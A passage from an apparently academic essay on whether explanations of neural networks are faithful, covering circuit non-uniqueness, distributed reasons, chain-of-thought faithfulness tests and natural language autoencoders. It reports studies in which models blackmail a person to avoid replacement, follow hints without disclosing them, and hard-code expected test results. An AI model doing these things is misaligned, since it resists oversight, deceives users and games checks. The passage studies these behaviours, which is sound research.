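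*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found a more serious kind of non-uniqueness. It varied seven choices that researchers must make when searching for circuits, all within defensible limits, and the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. It also traced the effects through to a statement for a regulator, where two careful analysts could file different explanations of the same model.

The number of accounts that fit may also depend on the question the model is answering. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) examined groups of neurons in three families of pretrained language models and tested every subset of each group. Alternatives were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. We therefore can't use the huge counts from XOR networks to estimate how many accounts fit a particular answer by a language model. Those counts do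 show that an account can pass the standard tests without being unique, and the studies of larger models give us no reason to assume uniqueness.

### Explanations that still fail

An explanation can be unfaithful even when more than one account fits the network. The theorem applies only to algorithms that give the same answers as the network, so it does not support an explanation that implies different answers. With restricted maps, an algorithm that gives the same answers can also fail to fit, as the one that stored only the first object did in the two-pairs task.

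Some claims don't depend on an alignment map. If swapping two candidates' genders reverses a model's choice, "I would have chosen the same candidate whatever their gender" is false under every interpretation of the network. Likewise, a lender's claim that the postcode made no difference is false if changing only the postcode changes the decision. Non-identifiability mainly affects claims about intermediate steps, such as a carry or a comparison.

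For those claims, a sensible standard is that an explanation can state a step as fact if every account that passes under a reasonable class of maps includes it, but not if the accounts disagree about it. Applying this standard doesn't require settling which account is uniquely right. The choice of maps affects the result, so researchers should report that choice along with the score.

Claude's reply about 36+59 doesn't meet this standard. With a flexible enough map, someone can find almost anything in a network, so the possibility that some map would reveal a carry is weak support for the reply. Someone defending the reply would have to produce the map, show that it works for sums it was not fitted to, and show that Claude adds less accurately without the variable it identifies. The carry found in Llama failed the last of these tests.

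## Whether a distributed computation contains separate reasons

Even when researchers agree on how a network computes an answer, they may be unable to say which reason produced it. In everyday explanations, we assume that there is a fact about this. If a lender's model rejects a woman who has high debt and a missed payment, we expect to find out whether it did so because of the debt, the missed payment or both. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that for some neural networks there is no such fact.

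### Propositional modularity

Ramsey and colleagues begin with an example in which Alice goes to her office. She wants to send some emails there and to talk to her research assistant, who she believes will be in. We ordinarily allow that only her desire to talk to him made her go, even though her desire to send emails would have been enough on its own.

The same can happen with beliefs. A butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, and he infers that the butler is lying. He may have inferred this from his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both, and we assume that one of these three explanations is correct.

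Ramsey and colleagues call the assumption behind these examples propositional modularity. On this view, beliefs and desires are meaningful, functionally discrete states that cause behaviour and other beliefs and desires. "Functionally discrete" means that a person can gain or lose them more or less one at a time, and that one can contribute to a decision while another does not. Henry, for example, might wake from a nap having forgotten only that his car keys are in the refrigerator.

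### Two networks that judged simple statements

To show how a system could lack such states, they trained a small network, Network A, to judge the truth of sixteen statements, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). They coded each statement as sixteen 0s and 1s, eight for the animal and eight for the attribute. Sixteen input units passed this code to four hidden units, which fed one output unit. Training adjusted the connections until the output was above 0.9 for every true statement and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", which were not in its training set.

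Each of the network's judgements uses many connections, and each connection helps to encode many statements, so no separate part of the network stores a statement such as "Dogs have legs". A person might still cite that statement, along with the fur, paws and fleas that cats share with dogs, to explain why the network accepted "Cats have legs". Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of one particular statement played a causal role.

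They then trained Network B on the same sixteen statements and a seventeenth, "Fish have eggs". An older kind of memory model, which gives each statement its own node, would have needed one more node. Networks A and B differed in many places instead, and none of the differences corresponded to the new statement. The comparison would be more convincing if they had also trained Network A a second time, because two networks can end up with different connections even after the same training.

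They argued that if human memory works like Network A, beliefs as we ordinarily understand them don't exist, but they did not claim that memory does work this way. They conceded that the argument would be seriously undermined if someone found a hidden code that stored each statement separately.

### Three replies

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, accepts that we are committed to something like propositional modularity but finds a gap in the argument, because a representation can be spread over many units and still have effects of its own. She compares it to the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which geneticists say causes the disease, although the chemical structure that makes up the gene may have no distinct role in biochemistry. Similarly, a belief could be a distinct cause in psychology without being a distinct part of the network.

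Egan also denies that common sense includes any theory of how the brain stores beliefs. Six-year-olds are good at explaining people's actions by their beliefs and desires, and there is no evidence that they have views about the underlying machinery. In her view, only a much stranger discovery would refute these explanations, such as finding that most people are robots under remote control.

Her reply shows that a distributed state can be a reason, but it doesn't show that a particular network contains separate reasons. We can say that Alice went because she wanted to see her assistant, and not because she wanted to send emails, only if the two desires had different effects that day.

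Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, tried to show that such differences are possible. They took the argument to assume that when a set of units and connections is active, every representation it encodes is active too. They presented a counterexample, which Egan describes as a very simple distributed network in which a single representation can be added or deleted. One can still object that the parts of such a model that act separately may not be truly distributed.

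Daniel Dennett's reply is more radical, because he denies that beliefs have to be inner parts. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he compares them to centres of gravity, which help us predict how objects move although nobody could find one by taking an object apart. He also argues that a pattern in a noisy picture is real if describing it and listing the exceptions takes less information than listing every dot. He thinks beliefs are patterns of this kind in people's behaviour. Two observers might find different patterns in the same behaviour, and if both predict it equally well, there may be no deeper fact about who is right.

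Dennett's view therefore allows that there may be no answer to why Alice went to her office. Egan objects that this changes what people mean. If we say someone gave up smoking because she believed it was damaging her health, "because" seems to work as it does in "the fire started because the electrical system was overloaded". Applied to a language model, Dennett's view would make a stated reason true if it fitted the pattern of the model's answers. That is close to defining faithfulness by prediction, and it can't distinguish two methods that always give the same answers.

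### Separable directions in language models

Researchers can now look for the kind of hidden code that Ramsey and colleagues thought unlikely. Such a code could exist through superposition, in which the same neurons encode several concepts as separate directions. Ramsey and colleagues also replied to critics that a network has only one activation pattern at a time. Superposition weakens this reply because a single pattern can be the sum of several directions, each with its own effects.

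The clearest evidence for separate reasons comes from interventions. For example, when researchers replaced Claude's representation of Texas with one of California, its answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento". They could change this one consideration, among many in the network, without destroying the rest of the computation.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied a task much like Network A's. Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters classified statements as true or false. In each model, the researchers found one or two neurons, which they call the core, that had a large effect on the verdict. When they set the core's activity to what it would have been for a matching statement with the opposite truth value, the model lost 53% to 57% of its preference for the correct verdict.

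Remarkably few neurons carry much of the verdict, but they carry "true" or "false", not the facts that support it. If we found such neurons in Clouseau, we would know where he stores the conclusion that the butler is lying, but not whether he reached it from the hotel or the train. Some of the preference also came from outside the core, since the models still favoured the correct verdict on average when the core was reversed.

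Other evidence makes it harder to read reasons from activations. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to a model's activations. In five of seven model families, the cosine similarity of the two additions was typically between −0.3 and −0.15, meaning that each layer partly cancelled what the previous layer had added.

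Patrawala and colleagues suggest that layers produce candidate features and the next layer removes the unsuitable ones. If so, a researcher who finds "missed payment" in an activation may have found a consideration that the network was about to discard. This makes it harder to identify the reasons behind an answer, but it also suggests that the network does have separate reasons, because it must handle two features separately to remove one and reinforce the other.

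Ramsey and colleagues' argument therefore doesn't apply to every answer a language model gives. It may still apply to some, because finding one separable consideration doesn't show that everything else the model has learned is separable.

### Three routes and a threshold

Even if the reasons are completely separate, there may be no single reason to name. Suppose three routes in a network add to the score for "yes", and the network answers "yes" if the total is at least 4. Route A adds 3, and routes B and C add 2 each.

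| Routes removed | Remaining score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | Yes |
| A | 4 | Yes |
| B | 5 | Yes |
| C | 5 | Yes |
| A and B | 2 | No |
| A and C | 2 | No |
| B and C | 3 | No |

The routes together produce the answer, and removing any two of them changes it. A researcher who removed only one at a time would see no change and wrongly conclude that none of them mattered.

The Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing credit among the members of a team, avoids this mistake. To calculate it, we add the routes one at a time, in every order, and record which one changes the answer to "yes". No route reaches 4 alone, but any two together do, so the second route added always changes the answer. Each route comes second in two of the six orders, so each gets a third of the credit.

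The shares are equal even though A contributes more than B or C, because A's extra point doesn't change which combinations reach 4. If we divide the score instead of the answer, A gets 3/7 and the others get 2/7 each. The shares of the answer also depend on the threshold. If it were 5, the answer would always require A, and the shares would be 2/3 for A and 1/6 each for B and C.

With a threshold of 4, "the network answered yes because of A" is misleading. A contributed the most, but none of the three routes was necessary or sufficient for that answer. Joseph Halpern's theory of actual causality supports a similar conclusion. Roughly, it defines a cause as a minimal set of factors whose change would have changed the outcome. Under this definition, each pair of routes is a cause, of which a single route is only a part.

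### Parallel and backup routes

Redundancy of this kind seems to be common in language models. In *How to think step-by-step*, Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied Llama-2 7B as it reasoned about invented categories. For example, the model might be told that every wumpus is shy and that Max is a wumpus, then asked whether Max is shy. The researchers found several parallel pathways that generated answers, some drawing on the question and others on the reasoning the model had already written. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which summarises this result, the shortcuts and the step-by-step route converge in later layers.

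A route can also become more important when another fails. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They disabled one attention layer at a time by replacing its output with output from other prompts. A later attention layer often then contributed more to the answer. Some late multi-layer perceptrons, which normally reduce the score of the leading answer, also reduced it less.

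For the middle layers, these two responses together made up for about 70% of the loss. For example, if a layer added 1 point to an answer's score, disabling it would lower the score by only about 0.3. McGrath and colleagues ask which component is responsible for the answer, the layer that acted in the intact network or the ones that compensated for its loss. The layer that acted should count as responsible for the original answer. If Alice went in to see her assistant, emails were not her reason, even though they would have brought her in anyway.

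Later work suggests that compensation often isn't a second reason. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) disabled single attention heads, the smaller units that make up attention layers. They found compensation across several families of models, but it was incomplete and varied greatly between prompts. Possibly 30% of it came from normalisation, a step that rescales activations to a standard size. Removing a head tends to shrink the activation, so the rescaling enlarges everything that remains, even though no other route has taken over the head's job.

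Ahmad and colleagues argue that even the components that seem to step in were already active. They varied the strength of the core neurons' signal, λ, from 1 (normal) through 0 (removed) to −1 (reversed), and measured how much other components then contributed to the original verdict. For most of them, this followed a straight line:

contribution = a + γλ

Here a and γ are fixed numbers for each component and type of statement. Suppose a is 0.5 and γ is −1.5. The component contributes −1 in the normal run, so it opposes the verdict. It contributes 0.5 when the core's signal is gone and 2 when that signal is reversed. A true backup would start to contribute only when the signal became weak enough.

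Of the 81 components tested, 68 responded reliably to the core, and 52 of these opposed it. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the components' contributions at other strengths well. An accurate explanation of the normal run would therefore list an opposing component as counting against the answer, although an experiment that disabled the core might make it look like a second reason in favour. Normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the responses checked, much less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate. But the tests covered only a few kinds of task, and the components were chosen for their obvious connection to truth or falsity, so compensation may work differently in other cases.

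*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) concludes that to explain a self-repairing model, we must describe how causal responsibility shifts when part of the model is disrupted. We need that description to predict what would happen if a route failed, but an explanation of one answer shouldn't have to include it, because nothing was disrupted when the model gave that answer.

Most of these measurements come from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and Barez and colleagues warn that results from small models may not carry over perfectly to larger ones. At least one commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had parallel routes, with a shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the route through Texas. There is much less evidence about backup routes in commercial models.

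### What a sentence can truthfully report

An explanation can report a joint cause, such as "any two of the three routes would have been enough". In other cases, every part is necessary. When Claude added 36 and 59, one route estimated the size of the sum and another found its last digit. Neither was enough to determine the answer alone, so an accurate explanation would mention both. Barez and colleagues are wrong to think that a single narrative can't describe two simultaneous routes, because one sentence can describe both.

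An explanation can also rank its reasons. US credit rules require lenders to state the "principal reasons" for a rejection, and the plural leaves room for a ranking. But the ranking depends on what is measured. Route A ranks first by contribution to the score but ties with the other routes by power over the answer. "Your debt counted most heavily against you" is a claim about contribution to the score, and it doesn't imply that the applicant would have been approved with less debt.

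Contrastive explanation is often more useful. It says why the model gave one answer and not a particular alternative, so different alternatives can call for different reasons. Suppose a lender's model can reject an application, approve it or refer it to a member of staff, and chooses the option with the highest total score:

| Factor | Reject | Approve | Refer |
|---|---|---|---|
| High debt | 5 | 0 | 5 |
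| Missed payment | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Steady income | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 4 | 6 |

The model rejects the application. Without the debt, the scores would be 2, 4 and 1, and it would approve. Without the missed payment, they would be 5, 4 and 6, and it would refer. So the debt explains why it rejected the applicant instead of approving her, and the missed payment explains why it didn't refer her. "Why was I rejected?" has no single answer until she says which alternative she means.

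Researchers can ask the same kind of question inside a network. Ahmad and colleagues scored each verdict by its margin, the average score of the words for the correct verdict minus the average for the opposite one. A component that raises both averages equally has no effect on the margin, however active it is. In a real network, contributions don't simply add up as they do in the table, so a researcher would have to change each factor and run the model again.

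Asking why a network gave one answer rather than another doesn't always single out one reason. In the three-route network, no route alone made the difference between "yes" and "no", so the accurate explanation is still that any two routes would have been enough.

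## Written reasoning that helps produce the answer

A chain of thought, unlike a post-hoc explanation, can help produce the answer. Whether the text influenced the answer is a different question from whether it accurately describes what influenced the answer, though the two are easy to confuse.

For example, in Claude's working for 5 × cos(23423), the written 0.8 may well have helped produce the 4, but the text didn't show that Claude had worked backwards to 0.8 from the user's suggestion.

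### Shortening, corrupting and rewording the text

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, devised what became the usual tests. They gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight sets of multiple-choice questions. One question stated that 30% of "Huhulians" own a TV and that 24% of those own at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly chose 7.2%. The researchers intervened on such reasoning in three ways:

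- Truncation. They cut the text off after each sentence and asked for an answer. If the model already gave its final answer, the remaining sentences had made no difference to it.
- Error insertion. They had another model put a mistake into one sentence, such as 20% in place of 24%, and let the original model continue from there. It now calculated 6%, which wasn't an option, and chose 4.67%.
- Paraphrase. They had another model reword the text. If the original wording had contained a hidden code, accuracy should have fallen, but it barely changed.

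The reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. It changed the answer of a smaller, 13-billion-parameter model more often than the large model's on seven of the eight tasks. A model relies less on written reasoning when it can answer the question without it.

These tests measure how much the written reasoning influences the answer. If a model solved an easy sum immediately and then wrote out the method it had used, its text would fail the truncation test even though the description was true. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that influence on the answer is neither necessary nor sufficient for faithfulness. They also had no independent evidence of the model's internal process to compare the text with.

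### Tracking confidence through the reasoning

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, examined both questions in the same traces. After each step of the reasoning, they measured the model's confidence in the answer it would eventually give:

cᵢ = p(final answer | prompt, first i steps)

If confidence is high at c₀ and stays there, the text has done little to produce the answer, but if confidence rises, the text has probably helped. The researchers then added hints to the prompts, such as a Stanford professor's opinion, and selected the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.

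On common-sense questions, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on a stronger model's reasoning, often became more confident in the hinted answer as it reasoned, so the text influenced the answer even though it never acknowledged the hint behind it. On graduate-level science questions, when QwQ-32B credited the hint, its confidence in the hinted answer was high from the start and hardly moved, so the text had little effect on the answer even though it named a real cause.

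The published curves are averages, so they could hide rises and falls in individual traces that cancel out. The contrast also partly reflects how well each model could answer without writing first. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 20% on the five-option common-sense questions when it answered immediately, no better than guessing, so it usually had no settled answer to rationalise in its text.

### Resampling instead of editing

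If a hand-written edit to a model's reasoning doesn't change the answer, the model may have ignored the edited sentence because it didn't fit, even if the reasoning does affect the answer. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by resampling, which means cutting the text at a chosen sentence and having the model continue from there many times. To test how expressing doubt affects the answer, for example, they select continuations in which the model expresses doubt in its own words.

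They tested this in a scenario where a model can blackmail a man named Kyle over an affair to avoid being replaced. Sentences written by hand had no effect on the model's nearby plans 24.5% of the time, compared with 11.4% for resampled ones. Hand-written sentences also barely changed how often the model chose to blackmail him, while some kinds of resampled sentence eliminated blackmail.

Models also tend to restate an idea after someone removes it. Macar and colleagues therefore resample until the idea no longer appears, and count the attempts. Statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them barely changed the rate of blackmail. Removing sentences about how to carry out the blackmail had a larger effect. The measure itself partly explains this larger effect, because it uses only traces in which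 the idea never returns, and a trace without a plan for blackmail is unlikely to end in blackmail.

Macar and colleagues take the first result as evidence against the view that self-preservation drives the blackmail. But they removed a sentence, and the threat of replacement was still in the prompt. The model could respond to that threat without writing about it, so a sentence can accurately report something that influences the model even if the sentence itself has no influence.

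Resampling also showed how an unmentioned hint can affect the answer through the written reasoning. For each of 40 questions on which a hint had swayed DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B, the researchers chose one reasoning trace that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then removed the hint from the question and gave the model longer and longer portions of the trace. The hinted answer usually became more common gradually, with no single decisive sentence. The model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had seen a hint, which suggests that the hint made it less likely to reconsider.

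### The direct route and the route through the text

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, describe the problem with three variables: the prompt P, the chain of thought C and the answer A. Information can travel from P to C to A, or directly from P to A. They consider reasoning faithful if the information that matters takes the route through the text, and they divide this into three properties:

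- Sufficiency. The text determines the answer, so the uncertainty that remains once we know the text, H(A | C), is low.
- Completeness. The prompt adds nothing about the answer that the text lacks, so I(P; A | C) = H(A | C) − H(A | P, C) is close to zero. Barez and colleagues use the same word for a different requirement, that the text disclose every critical cause.
- Necessity. Changing the text changes the answer.

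Suppose a vague text leaves four options equally likely, but the text and prompt together determine the answer. Then H(A | C) is 2 bits and H(A | P, C) is 0, so the prompt supplies 2 bits directly and the text is neither sufficient nor complete. If the text instead ends with "so the answer is B", and the model always gives the answer the text states, H(A | C) falls to 0 and the prompt supplies 0 bits directly.

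Jia and colleagues call the three properties logically independent, but this isn't quite true under their formulas. I(P; A | C) cannot exceed H(A | C), so a text that fully determines the answer is automatically complete. Necessity is separate, because a model might write "so the answer is B" but take its answer from the prompt.

To check their measures, Jia and colleagues compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint 89.4% of the time and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B 54.3%. Most of the measures ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful. One measure of necessity, which blocks the answer's access to the text and records how far the model's probabilities shift, ranked DeepSeek's model higher. Jia and colleagues attribute this to a bias in the measure. The ranking may instead be correct, since a model can rely more on its text while disclosing hints less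 often, and Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that models of this kind depend unusually heavily on their text.

Written reasoning can be sufficient, complete and necessary and still misdescribe how the model reached its answer. Suppose a hint leads a model to write a one-sided argument for option B, and the model then chooses B because of that argument. The text has all three properties but omits the hint. The information-flow account is therefore a good account of how the text influences the answer, but it needs a separate check on the text's content.

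It has nevertheless been useful in training. Jia and colleagues limited how much a model could learn through the direct route while training it on arithmetic problems with hints that were right 75% of the time. The models' reasoning then contained the hinted number more often, though a trace can also contain that number just because it states the answer. In a code-repair task, some of the same methods made models much more likely to reveal in their reasoning that they were hard-coding the expected test results, but didn't stop them from doing it.

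Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, come closer to testing the description. They identify which earlier steps a text presents as support for each later step, then measure how much the model's predictions depend on those steps and on the others. If 6 bits of dependence come from the stated support and 2 from other steps, the unfaithful share is 2/8, or 25%. Answers with a higher unfaithful share were consistently more uncertain, but they weren't consistently more likely to be wrong. The prompt counts as available at every step, so this measure too would miss an undisclosed hint.

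### Whether the text is the reasoning on hard problems

Some researchers argue that a model must write down its reasoning to solve hard problems. If the text is the reasoning, there may be no hidden reasoning for it to misdescribe. Results from Lewis-Lim and colleagues fit the first part of this argument. Writing out its reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on law-school logic puzzles from 32% to 89%, but left its score on common-sense questions almost unchanged.

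There is also a theoretical reason to expect this. A network has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of dependent steps before it produces a token. Writing a result down lets the next pass through the network start from it. For example, a model can decide whether a long string of digits contains an odd number of 1s by writing, after each digit, whether the count so far is odd or even. The text it writes then grows in proportion to the length of the string. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) proves that if an idealised network writes only dots before its answer, the number of dots it needs for this task grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the string.

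Such proofs concern problems that grow without limit, and a given model may solve a fairly hard problem without writing out any steps. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested models on arithmetic with five to seven nested operations without letting them reason in writing. GLM-5 got 12% right and GPT-5.5 got 99.8%. A stronger model may therefore not need written steps for a problem that a weaker model can solve only by writing them out.

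Even when a model needs the written text to reach its answer, the text doesn't contain all of its reasoning. Someone multiplying large numbers on paper needs the written digits, but the paper doesn't show how they knew that 7 × 8 is 56 or why they chose that method. Similarly, a model's text doesn't show the full pass through the network, with its parallel routes, that produces each token. Barez and colleagues also describe silent corrections, in which a model writes a wrong value but later uses the right one, which depend on something outside the written steps.

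### Filler tokens and swapped traces

The argument also assumes that the written reasoning helps because of its meaning. Lanham and colleagues tested this by replacing the reasoning with rows of dots. The dots didn't improve accuracy, so they concluded that extra computation alone did not explain the benefit of reasoning.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that a network can learn to use filler tokens such as dots. They trained a small model to decide whether a list contains three items that sum to zero. It reached perfect accuracy with dots before the answer but did poorly without them. At each dot, the network can add one pair of items, and a later layer can look for a third item that completes the sum. This works because the calculation for each pair doesn't depend on the result for any other. The model learned to use the dots only when its training also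 included written solutions that divided the work in this parallel way.

Recent large models benefit from filler without such training. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) gave DeepSeek V3 small systems of equations. A simplified example is to find 3y − 79 when x = 51 and y = 2x − 21. Adding filler dots raised the model's accuracy from 31% to 61%. The researchers found intermediate values, such as y, in the activations at the dots. When they copied what the network had stored at the dots from one problem into another, the first problem's answer typically rose from 236th to 15th in the model's ranking of possible outputs, though the model gave that answer only 6% of the time. The model was therefore using information held at the dots that a reader could not see in the text.

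With ordinary written reasoning, by contrast, each value appeared in the activations just before the model wrote it, which is modest evidence that the written steps matched the computation.

Baherwani and colleagues found that filler text, in this case counting from 1 to 100, raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on nested arithmetic from 46% to 57%, but they describe such gains as small compared with those from written reasoning. Some of the benefit may not come from hidden reasoning, because in one test on Qwen3-235B, filler still helped when the researchers prevented the network from reading the question at the filler positions.

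Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, found that even detailed reasoning can help without being about the problem. They trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes. One model learned to write a log of a standard search algorithm before each path, listing the squares the algorithm examined. Another learned from logs that the researchers had swapped between mazes, so that each log described the wrong maze. On new mazes of the same type, a model trained without logs found a correct path 10.0% of the time. The first model did so 79.9% of the time and the second 83.3%, though none of the second model's correct paths came with a valid log.

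This shows that a text can improve answers for reasons other than its apparent meaning. It doesn't show that other models ignore the meaning, because the second model had no chance to learn to use a log's content. The first model's logs were valid for 97.7% of its correct paths. But in a separate test of difficulty, that share fell from 93% on easy mazes to 52% on the hardest. We would expect it to rise if the model did more of its reasoning in the text as problems got harder. However, one wrong line invalidates a log and harder mazes need longer logs, so the strictness of the check may explain part of the drop.

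An improvement in a model's answers after it writes out steps is therefore weak evidence that it followed those steps. Lanham and colleagues found better evidence when they inserted an error into the TV question, because the model's new result, 6%, was the one the altered figure implied.

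## Text decoded from a network's activations

When DeepSeek V3 computed intermediate values at a row of dots, its text didn't show them, so researchers had to look for them in the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into readable prose. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after compressing it, and here the compressed form is English. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an announcement for general readers, describes this as turning Claude's thoughts into text, which is more than the training can guarantee.

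### How the autoencoder works

One modified copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt with the activation in place of one word and writes four or five snippets describing the activation. Another copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from and rebuilds the activation from the snippets.

If h is the original activation, z is the description and R(z) is the rebuilt activation, training reduces the average squared distance between the two:

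L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a closer match. Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the autoencoder gives an error of 3, the FVE is 0.7. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached FVEs between 0.6 and 0.8.

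This loss doesn't require the description to be readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added a warm start and a penalty. In the warm start, which comes before the main training, both copies learn from examples that pair an activation with a summary of the preceding text. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote these summaries by guessing what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. In early experiments without a warm start, some autoencoders produced garbled text even as their FVE rose. The penalty increases as the verbalizer's choice of words moves away from what it learned in the warm start. The fluent style of the descriptions therefore comes from another model's guesses and isn't evidence that the descriptions are accurate.

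### Cases checked by other methods

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model usually ended the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the description decoded from its activations already mentioned a rabbit.

To test whether this reflected a plan, the researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, scaled the difference between the results, and added it to the model's activation at the line break. When the scale was large enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The change succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one that ended "a mouse in a house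 of a cat".

Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same replacement in Claude 3.5 Haiku, at the layer where earlier research had located the planning, consistently produced "mouse". The evidence is therefore stronger for Haiku than for Opus.

In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. In one conversation, the prompt's most obvious cue for Russian was the word "vodka", but the descriptions mentioned Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced it with "champagne". They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

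In another conversation, Opus 4.6 had to use a tool to solve a sum. The answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested it had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that. A graph of the computation, made much like the one for 36+59, confirmed this.

One weakness of the rhyme test is that adding a "mouse" direction might make any model write "mouse", whether or not it had planned a rhyme. A further experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model nearly always gave an even number. They edited the description to say that even numbers were penalised instead of rewarded. Steering with this edit produced more odd numbers than steering with a random direction, although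 the edit didn't mention odd numbers. But the model's behaviour in this setting was fragile, and the experiment didn't seem to work through Anthropic's public interface.

### Identifying a state and describing what it does

Šekrst and Geld object that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be false about what the activation does. In their example, one part of the description identifies a state by listing words that activate it, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately". The other part characterises the state, meaning that it describes the state's role, by claiming that the model has decided to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may need only the identifying part. If the characterising part does affect the rebuilt activation, it improves the score when it brings that activation closer to the original, whether or not the claim is true.

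A small invented example shows how a false sentence can pass the test perfectly. Suppose a lender's model has an activation made up of two numbers. The first, d, is 1 if the applicant has high debt, and the second, m, is 1 if she has missed a payment. Otherwise they are 0. The model rejects an applicant exactly when m is 1, and uses d only to decide whether to enclose a leaflet about debt. For an applicant with both problems, the activation is (1, 1), and the verbalizer writes:

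"The applicant has high debt and a missed payment. The model is rejecting her because of the debt."

The reconstructor sets d to 1 if the text mentions high debt and m to 1 if it mentions a missed payment. It rebuilds (1, 1) with no error, and would do the same if the second sentence correctly gave the missed payment as the reason, or if there were no second sentence. The FVE could therefore be 1 across all applicants even if the verbalizer gave the wrong reason for every rejection. Intervening would expose the mistake, because setting d to 0 would not change the rejection, while setting m to 0 would reverse it.

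A limit on the length of descriptions encourages the verbalizer to drop sentences that don't help, whether they are true or false.

The reconstruction can even depend on a false sentence. Suppose the verbalizer never mentions missed payments, but writes "because of the debt" whenever m is 1. If the reconstructor learns to interpret this phrase as m = 1, the match is still perfect, and deleting the false claim would ruin the match. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found private codes of this kind in all five standard training runs on artificial texts whose true content was known. When a separately trained reconstructor read the descriptions, the share of coded claims that affected the result fell from 53–89% to 8–23%.

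Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of hidden codes in their autoencoders. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely reduced the FVE. But these tests mainly detect codes that depend on the exact wording. A code in which "debt" stands for a missed payment could survive translation, since "debt" has a French equivalent.

Studies of autoencoders for real models also suggest that reconstruction is a poor test of individual claims. Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, in descriptions of activations from Qwen2.5-7B, and only about 2% of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. The true share of claims that matter is probably higher, because the test often failed to detect information that was known to be present.

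Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used a reconstructor as a judge and gave it the original activation for comparison, an advantage no human reader would have. It selected the correct description over one from a different conversation in all 320 comparisons. When the incorrect description differed by a single false claim, it selected the correct one 60.2% of the time, which is compatible with guessing given 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points. Denamganaï treated the verbalizer's own descriptions as correct, so errors already in them may have made the task harder. The false claims were about the conversation, so claims about the model's processing remain untested.

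### Which claims each check supports

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the descriptions to generate hypotheses, which they check by other methods, and don't treat a good reconstruction as proof that a description is accurate. They recommend reading for recurring themes instead of trusting single claims. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, their autoencoder named a particular set of royal annals that the text didn't mention. Claims about themes were true more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were true more often than isolated ones.

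They also found that deleting true claims from a description usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Šekrst and Geld's explanation is that true claims tend to be closer to the text's content. As this explanation predicts, false claims on a related subject also mattered more than unrelated ones. All of these claims were about the input, so the results don't show how often a description is right about the model's processing.

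The checks support different claims:

| Check | What it supports | What it leaves open |
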